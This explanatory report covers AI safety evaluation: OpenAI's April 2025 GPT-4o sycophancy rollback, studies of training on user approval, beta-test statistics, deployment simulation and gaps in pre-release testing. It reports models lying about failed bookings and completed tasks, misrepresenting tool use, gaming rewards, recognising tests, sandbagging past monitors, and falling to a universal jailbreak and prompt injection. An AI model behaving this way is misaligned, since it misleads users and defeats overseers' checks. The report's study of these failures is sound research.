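Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to please users at the expense of truth or good judgement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives mathematically when this kind of training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes the tendency worse. If flattering answers are more common among the model's highest-scoring answers than among its answers as a whole, training harder on the same reward produces more flattery.

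### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI updated it every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of its two post-mortems, explains that the April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

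OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and put the best few into A/B tests. Staff called the winning version HH. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, also generally looked good.

The people who talked to HH at length were less happy with it. OpenAI has expert testers spend time with each new model, which it calls a "vibe check". OpenAI says some of them felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, according to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem before the release. If the employees are right, OpenAI had found the fault and chose to launch anyway, and better tests alone wouldn't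 have prevented the release.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI relied on the good figures and launched despite the testers' unease.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users started complaining almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI found that the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company edited the system prompt late on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

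The first post-mortem, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on Tuesday and attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, three days later, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This corresponds to *w* becoming too large in the bookshop example.

Rolling back HH didn't fully solve the problem. The restored version, from late March, was one of the "last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. The Times later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was live for only a few days, so it can hardly explain most of these cases.

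OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. For some releases, it planned an optional "alpha" stage in which interested users would give direct feedback before launch. This could help if those users describe what bothers them, but if they only give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, OpenAI will get more of the same signal that misled it in April.

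### What has happened since

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic by scoring its answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones and using the scores as a reward signal. On OpenAI's offline test, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI still uses people's reactions to train GPT-5's router, which decides which model answers a question. The training signals include how often users switch models, which answers they prefer, and measured correctness.

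Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question". The company said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a programmer complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in answers where it hadn't before.

In October 2025, OpenAI's safety and growth aims conflicted. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. The same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

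When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, some of its remaining users were furious. Fortune (2026) put the number of remaining users at about 100,000 a day, or 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users. Many people had mocked the model for its flattery, while others valued its personality and thought its successors cold, so no single weight on thumbs-up ratings will suit both groups.

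Developers have begun publishing sycophancy results, but the tests can be narrow. xAI reports a rate of 0.04% for Grok 4.6, up from 0.01% for Grok 4.5. Its test measures how often the model gives up a correct answer to agree with a user who confidently states a wrong one. A model could pass this test and still flatter the bookshop owner, who hoped for a kind answer but never stated a wrong one.

### Experiments on training for approval

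Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on user ratings could go badly wrong. The researchers had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and rate its answers. The conversations covered therapy-like talk, travel bookings, advice on risky behaviour, and politics. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the good and bad ratings, then repeated the process.

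Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the tool failed but the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted such encouragement.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users responsive to this kind of encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

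The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it did improve the model's test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model steered users away from booking instead.

These results show what can happen but not how often, because the users were simulated and the researchers deliberately designed some of them to prefer harmful answers. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

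Meta's experiment used real people and milder rewards. Han and colleagues compared a baseline with two versions trained to earn hearts, one moderately and one aggressively.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

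The "bye" column shows reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developer wanted. Users often added hearts to friendly farewells, so the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished talking. The biggest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Meta also found that its reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes marked down justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped with the refusals, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to correct how they were scored.

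Neither experiment shows that ratings are the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each stage of training. When the models had learned only from ordinary text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

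This is good evidence that users aren't to blame for all sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out thumbs ratings as a cause in GPT-4o. The three open models learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers, while OpenAI added live users' ratings to a reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Yang and colleagues do show that a developer can't cure sycophancy just by ignoring thumbs ratings, and also has to examine the example answers it trains on.

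### Using feedback for tests instead of rewards

A developer could avoid much of this risk by using users' complaints to write tests. To turn the bookshop complaint into a test, someone has to decide what a good answer would have been. The model then passes if it mentions the loss, whether or not the user likes hearing it. A test also influences the model much less than a reward does. A developer might use a test to choose between ten candidate models, whereas a reward shapes the model over thousands of training steps, and at each step the model can learn to exploit the reward's flaws a little further.

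Meta's results support this, because the company used the same reward model to forecast hearts and to train the chatbot. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't trained to earn hearts, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But when Meta used the scores as a reward in training, the chatbot produced the goodbyes.

Even an accurate forecast of hearts predicts only hearts, and Han and colleagues warn against using one alone to approve a release. HH is the clearest example of the risk. Thumbs ratings had helped to train it, and OpenAI also used users' reactions as a test when it picked HH from the A/B results, which led it to choose a model that flattered users. Using feedback to find out what to measure is safer than using users' approval as the measurement.

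Developers can also later use a test's score as a training reward, as OpenAI did with its sycophancy score for GPT-5. Rewarding a model for less flattery is much better than rewarding it for more thumbs-ups, but the model may learn to score well without becoming more honest. The developer then needs a second test that is kept out of training and uses different conversations and preferably a different scorer.

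## What a beta can detect and what it misses

Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, whereas a beta can produce millions of conversations in a week. A beta can still miss serious faults, because a fault can happen many times without the developer hearing of it, and some will never happen to people with early access.

### The chance of seeing a failure

Let *p* be the probability that a conversation contains a particular failure, such as dangerous advice about a medicine. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − *p*. If conversations are independent of each other, the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one failure is

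1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that gets a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of answering each one harmfully. It would give one harmful answer a day on average, but the chance of at least one on any particular day is 63%, because some days would have none and others two or three.

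A developer usually has the opposite problem. It has seen no failures and wants to know how high *p* could still be. To find out, it can look for the value of *p* that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* conversations without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*.

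Drug regulators use the same "rule of 3". If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. The rule also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods for judging drug safety. If only 30 of those patients were over 80, the trial can't rule out a side effect that harms 1 in 10 people of that age.

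Both formulas assume that somebody checks every conversation and recognises the failure. That is roughly true of a test set but rarely true of a beta.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and its developer runs 5,000 test prompts that resemble ordinary use before release. The chance that any of them produces the dangerous advice is about 5%. If none does, the developer can conclude only that the rate is below 3 in 5,000, which is 60 times the true rate.

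The developer then opens a beta to 50,000 subscribers, who each hold 10 conversations a day for a week. That makes 3.5 million conversations and about 35 pieces of dangerous advice. If 1% of the people who get such advice report it, the developer can expect 0.35 reports and has about a 70% chance of receiving none.

The result depends heavily on the reporting rate. If 10% of those people reported the problem, the chance of at least one report would be 97%. If 0.1% did, it would be about 3%. People may not report bad medical advice at all, because they often can't tell it is bad.

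The absence of reports from a beta is also weaker evidence of safety than a check of every conversation. If users report a share *r* of failures, *n* conversations without a report provide only as much evidence as *n* × *r* checked conversations, and the upper bound on *p* becomes 3/(*nr*). Here, 3.5 million conversations are equivalent to 35,000 checked ones, so the developer can conclude that the rate is below about 9 in 100,000. This bound is better than the one from the test set, but 35 people received dangerous advice in the process.

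A developer therefore learns of a harm in a beta only after it has happened, and only if a user reports it. On average, 100 people would get dangerous advice for each one who reported it. The developer would need about 300 failures to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one report. That many failures would take 60 days, far longer than xAI and Anthropic waited before widening access to Grok and Cowork.

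Even one report of a failure may not be enough, because engineers may be unable to reproduce it. A single answer can be misleading, as Angell and colleagues found when they gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model with ordinary safety training. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when they sampled one answer to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

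Developers can rely less on reports if they use software to search the conversations. Suppose a program catches 80% of the dangerous advice and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. It would find 28 of the 35 failures, along with about 3,500 false alarms. Reviewing all of these at five minutes each would take nearly 300 hours. A large company could manage that, and the result is much better than a 30% chance of one report, provided the program is designed to detect that kind of failure.

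User reports are also a poor guide to how common a failure is. Guidance for drug companies advises against calculating the frequency of a side effect from voluntary reports by patients and doctors. If a beta produces 20 complaints about bad medical advice, there may have been 200 cases or 20,000.

### What more conversations can't fix

The formulas assume that later users will resemble early ones. Early subscribers can afford the plan and live where the company launched first, but they can also include many teenagers. While Snapchat's chatbot My AI was open only to subscribers, teenagers made up 35.5% of its daily users, compared with 14.5% of Snapchat's UK users.

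The risk also depends on what people use a chatbot for. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make their moral judgements for them or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but they were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If a beta's subscribers mostly write code, the developer will underestimate how often these problems arise when people ask about their relationships.

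Small differences in wording can matter as much. Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful requests as an ordinary user might. A request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, but one of its 25 rewordings had a 19% chance.

When a failure depends on who the user is, the number of people in a beta matters more than the number of conversations. If a chatbot would reinforce a delusion in only 1 person in 100,000, a beta with 50,000 subscribers has a 39% chance of including at least one such person. That chance is the same whether subscribers hold ten conversations a day or a hundred.

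Somebody who gets a chatbot to help with a fraud won't press thumbs-down. For successful misuse, *r* is therefore close to zero, and a lack of reports puts no useful limit on *p*, however large the beta is. A careful criminal may also wait for the free version, which doesn't require a payment card.

Some harms take longer to appear than most betas last. Testing a chatbot with a million subscribers for one week can't show how it affects them in the eighth week. Users may approve of the chatbot before the harm appears, as they did of GPT-4o's flattery. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted for them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

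Such harms are hard to spot even with a year of ratings. In more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different people had started giving ratings. They also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow one person from the first piece of bad advice to its consequences.

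A chatbot conversation can harm people who never see it. Sharma and colleagues describe Claude telling users that someone in their lives was "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. The user may be delighted with this answer, but a partner who loses a relationship over it has no feedback button and may not know a chatbot was involved.

A beta is the wrong test for the most severe failures. Suppose a developer will accept a catastrophic failure at most once in 10 million conversations. To be 95% confident that its model meets this standard, it needs 30 million conversations without such a failure, and it has to check them all. The hypothetical beta would take 60 days to produce that many. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10 million, the beta would have a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in that time.

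### What limited use can add to testing

A small release can reveal some failures that tests miss. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods revealed failures that the company's evaluations had missed. In response, OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and strengthened its safeguards before restoring access.

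OpenAI's pause of its staff's access to the model is good evidence for starting small, but weaker evidence for a paid beta. OpenAI was monitoring the model, so it didn't have to wait for a user to complain, and pausing access didn't take a product away from paying customers. A developer could get some of the same advantages in a paid beta by keeping it small and monitoring it closely, but would need to be just as willing to switch the model off.

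Limited use is valuable partly because people give the model real work instead of test questions. A developer that already runs a popular chatbot has millions of realistic conversations on file and can try a new model on them first.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in five steps:

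1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Software searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on OpenAI's list.
4. Another model grades the replies for each kind on the list. The share that fail is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

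In the invented example, a developer that replayed 350,000 old conversations would expect 3.5 pieces of dangerous medical advice and have a 97% chance of getting at least one. No subscriber would see them. The grader would still have to recognise the advice as dangerous, but the developer would no longer depend on users to recognise it.

OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with its GPT-5 series models, and the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might have been 15 or just under 7. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, which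 uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, got 7 right.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were uneven. The table gives some of the best and worst, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
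| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation's forecast of how often this happens was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI would have done better by assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. Overall, that assumption was about as accurate as the simulation, which was closer in 11 of 20 categories but had no better an average score. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed a good deal, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about before a release.

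Williams and colleagues acknowledge another weakness. They registered forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, but about six weeks later they replaced these with forecasts from an improved simulation. The new forecasts weren't strictly predictions made before release, though the team hadn't yet looked at the real results and so couldn't have fitted the forecasts to them.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, such as the way tools responded. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because making a simulation more realistic is easier than predicting how users will change. The error in forecasting emotional reliance may be harder to fix. The simulation replaces only one reply, so it can't show someone growing attached to the new model over several weeks. However, simulating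 several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

Tests that replay real conversations are also harder for models to recognise than ordinary tests. This matters because models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to pick out the tests from a mixture of material, the model labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of the material from traditional tests.

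Agents are harder to simulate, because a replayed agent with real tools could delete a real file. OpenAI therefore had a second model imitate the tools. It gave that model the original conversation, a copy of the code the agent had worked on, and examples of past tool responses. When a judge based on GPT-5.4 compared real and simulated sessions, it picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance.

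OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. New kinds of failure are harder to detect because software has to find a pattern nobody has described. When the researchers audited about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4, they assumed they would reliably notice a new kind of failure only if it appeared at least ten times. After allowing for chance, they put the threshold at about 3 in 100,000, which is higher than the rate of dangerous medical advice in the invented example.

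The simulation has selection effects too. OpenAI left out business customers, API traffic, conversations with attachments and people who had opted out of training. Everyone in the sample was using an older model, and people may ask a more capable one to do things they hadn't tried before. A company launching its first chatbot, as xAI was in 2023, has no conversations to replay. Such a company could now use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, but in OpenAI's tests using WildChat raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

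OpenAI now reports these forecasts when it releases models. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecast from simulations that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, but 40% more disallowed sexual content, rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI judged this increase acceptable. When it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, the median error was only a factor of 1.2.

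But OpenAI simulated only Sol, while free users got GPT-5.6 Terra. It also couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much. Without that check, outsiders have little reason to trust a forecast more than any other claim a company makes about its own product.

### Forecasting failures that tests haven't shown

Deployment simulation counts failures, so it is of little use when none occur. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that haven't happened. Their opening example is a model that gives safe answers throughout a small beta but reveals dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

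An ordinary test records whether each answer was good or bad. Jones and colleagues instead estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a bad answer, even if that chance is tiny. A thousand prompts may all get safe answers, but some of them will have come closer to failure than others. If the prompts have chances *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

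Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts most likely to produce a harmful response. Researchers found that the highest probability of such a response rises fairly regularly as the number of prompts increases. With each tenfold increase in prompts, the logarithm of that probability shrinks towards zero by roughly the same proportion.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of that chance has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it will be −2.25 for 10,000 prompts, a chance of about 1 in 180, and about −1.69 for 100,000 prompts, a chance of about 1 in 49. The developer has seen only safe answers, but it should expect one user in a group of 100,000 to enter a prompt that produces a bad answer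 about 2% of the time.

Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts and extend it. They tested this mainly on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, they were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, since they could lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

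A forecast that could be off by a factor of ten can show that a developer needs better safeguards, but it is too rough to prove that a model is safe. The experiments covered at most about a thousandfold increase in scale, much less than the jump from a small test to billions of queries. The method also assumes that later prompts will be like the early ones. This is least likely to hold for people trying to misuse the model, because they change their approach when something fails.

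Jones and colleagues suggest that a small beta could supply realistic prompts for the method. This would be a better use of a beta than waiting for complaints. The developer could collect a few thousand conversations, then privately generate many answers to each prompt. This would reveal failures too rare to appear in the beta, without exposing more subscribers to them.

Generating all those answers takes a lot of compute, but Angell and colleagues have a method that needs fewer of them. They alter the model's internal calculations to make an unsafe version that fails much more often, then correct for the difference. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely than the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They tested the method on small models. It requires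 access to the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside auditor usually doesn't.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure rare behaviour without access to a model's weights. The method keeps the prompts that produced the worst behaviour, generates similar ones, and repeats the process. If it kept the worst tenth each time, it would reach behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 10,000 after four rounds. It needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the failure measured in those two models was excessively long answers, which is mostly a problem of cost. The prompts were also artificial, so the probabilities aren't estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

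Eshra and colleagues point out that red teaming has the opposite weakness, since it finds failures without showing how likely they are. This is a drawback for everyday mistakes, because a developer needs to know which ones to fix first. It matters much less for the most dangerous failures, which the developer should fix before release however rare they are.

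## Which safety tests are shortened, skipped or left until later

A developer can fix the most dangerous failures before release only if a pre-release evaluation finds them. The evaluation of GPT-5.5, which was released on 23 April 2026, is a good example of a full one because OpenAI published a long account of it.

### The parts of a full evaluation

The tests in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The last column gives estimates, because developers rarely publish how long each part takes.

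| Part | What the tests involved | How easy it is to hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Virology questions and attacks on simulated networks | Questions are quick, long attacks are slow |
| Resistance to misuse | Experts trying to get past the safeguards | Slow, because every repair needs another test |
| Deception | Tasks that tempt the model to lie or cheat | Slow, because the model may notice the test |
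| Mental health | Long conversations with simulated users | Fairly quick, but shows nothing about effects over weeks |
| Child safety | Requests for sexual content involving minors | Quick |
| Prompt injection | Hidden instructions in material the model reads | Quick for known attacks, slow for new ones |
| Outside testers | Specialists and government institutes running their own tests | Slow to arrange and to repeat |

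Fixed questions are the easiest part of safety testing to speed up. OpenAI has 350 virology questions that it can put to each new model, all at once if it has enough computing power, and software can mark most answers of this kind. The child-safety test works in much the same way. It measures how often the model refuses sexual content involving minors, not how it treats a 13-year-old user.

Tests that use long tasks are slow and easy to cut short. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked GPT-5.5 to carry out a simulated attack on a company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts, and its performance on such tasks was still improving when it reached the institute's limit on computing. If a model's true success rate is one in ten, a tester has a 90% chance of missing the ability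 with one attempt and a 35% chance with ten.

Finding a flaw in safeguards against misuse can take much less time than fixing it. The institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it provided prevented the institute from checking whether the final ones worked. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak that other outside experts had found and verified, but this doesn't show whether the institute could have found a new one.

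Prompt injection testing also requires repairs and retests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) reported that the agent, when using its visual browser, ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages 95% of the time. When an attack required it to fetch private data, it resisted only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for an earlier agent built on o3. These figures are for the model without the filters and confirmation steps around it. OpenAI also tested by hand whether the agent would share sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight tasks, though eight is a small number for a product that can read people's email.

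Tests for deception are probably the hardest to speed up. Apollo Research, which specialises in them, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. In 22% of Apollo's samples, it also wrote that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). More computing power doesn't solve this problem, since a model that recognises one test can recognise others like it. The problem had become worse by September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, when the company pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing.

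Two outside evaluations suggest how long specialists get to test a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, two weeks before release. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models work on their own, spent 15 days testing OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025.

### Four kinds of gap

A gap in a company's testing can be any of four kinds, and each needs different evidence.

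| Gap | What would prove it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The test was not run | An admission by the developer, or its complete test records | xAI left three tests out for Grok Code Fast 1 |
| The test was run in less time | Start and end dates for the same test on two models | Testers' accounts of o3, but no full set of dates |
| The test was run on an earlier checkpoint or a simpler configuration | A record of which version each tester had | SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 |
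| The test was run after launch | The dates of the test and of the first user's access | OpenAI's bounty for breaking GPT-5.5's biology safeguards |

Developers' own admissions are the best evidence available to outsiders. xAI states in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) that it ran the same tests on this programming model as on Grok 4, except those for political bias, persuasion and sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that SecureBio tested versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the released model, and that SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model. OpenAI also describes a bounty programme that, after deployment, pays selected researchers to look for a universal jailbreak of the model's biology safeguards.

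A shorter schedule doesn't prove that a developer has cut its testing. If a test took 30 days last year and takes three days now, the developer may have dropped most of the work or run the same work on ten times as many chips. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what the testers did as well as how long they had.

The absence of a safety report doesn't show whether a company shortened, skipped or postponed its tests, or ran them without publishing the results. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without publicly disclosed safety testing, but readers could not tell from this whether xAI had tested the model. A late report is only slightly more informative. OpenAI released deep research to subscribers before publishing its safety report, and Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the delay doesn't show when the companies ran the tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*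 (2026) is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI revised its alignment section six days after publishing it, and the listed changes are clarifications and a longer account of the tests' limits, with no new tests.

Outsiders can sometimes show that a safeguard was missing without relying on the developer's account. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, wrote in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards when it was released in July. In August, around the time xAI announced new safeguards, the model still answered a direct request for instructions on making a nerve agent. It later began to refuse. His check shows that the product was unsafe in this respect, but not whether xAI missed the fault or found it and released the model anyway.

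### Pro models without results of their own

OpenAI's Pro models are the clearest case of safety tests being run on a simpler configuration than the one released. A Pro model, which is different from the Pro subscription, has the same underlying model as the ordinary version but uses more computing power on each answer, following several lines of reasoning in parallel. It is slower and much more expensive.

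On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro. The safety report it published was the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*. That month, two researchers wrote in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026; SOTA means "state of the art") that they could find no safety results for Pro. They argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world at several tasks relevant to catastrophic risks, including biological research.

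The testers found the problem by accident. While testing another company's model, they ran a set of biology questions on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which cost them $6,000. Pro did much better than they expected. On questions about scientific figures, it scored 78.3% without tools, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. They looked for OpenAI's own results to compare but found none for Pro. GPT-5.2 Pro had been on sale since December 2025, so they guessed that the leading model for some sensitive biology tasks had been available for two months without any safety tests.

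They soon corrected the post after readers pointed out that the problem went back at least to o3-pro in 2025 and that others had complained about it then. They had thought nobody had noticed it before. They also accepted that Pro was probably not a separate model. They still recommended that an independent team quickly test such releases, arguing that a model with extra computing power can be meaningfully more dangerous than the same model without it. They did not think GPT-5.4 Pro was likely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because OpenAI's filters also cover it.

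The corrected version supports only the claim that OpenAI published safety results for a simpler configuration and none for Pro, which is narrower than the title's claim. The researchers would have bet "significant money" that OpenAI had not tested Pro as thoroughly in private, but had no evidence of what it did internally.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it had not rerun the safety tests on the Pro version because the thinking model's results were "strong proxies" for Pro's. It did measure Pro's biological abilities separately, because the thinking model was close to the threshold at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards, and extra computing power can raise some scores.

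Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had already objected that o3-pro had no separate report. He pointed out that a system card is supposed to cover more than the model. He thought that if OpenAI had decided a full assessment wasn't worth the time, it should say so. OpenAI's statement about GPT-5 was an improvement by that standard.

### When extra computing power changes the result

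Whether the ordinary model is a good proxy depends on what the test measures. Suppose it solves a difficult laboratory problem in one attempt out of five. A Pro version that makes eight independent attempts and always recognises a correct one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁸ ≈ 0.83

If a system makes eight independent attempts at a task, each with a 20% chance of success, and always chooses a successful one when there is one, its success rate rises from 20% to 83% with the same underlying model. If it chooses at random, the rate stays at 20%. A real system will probably fall somewhere in between.

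Choosing among several drafts could make refusals more or less common, and testing the ordinary model can't show which. If the ordinary model complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time, there is a 7.7% chance that at least one of eight drafts complies. A selection step that favours the most detailed answer could therefore make compliance nearly eight times as common, while one that favours refusals would almost eliminate it.

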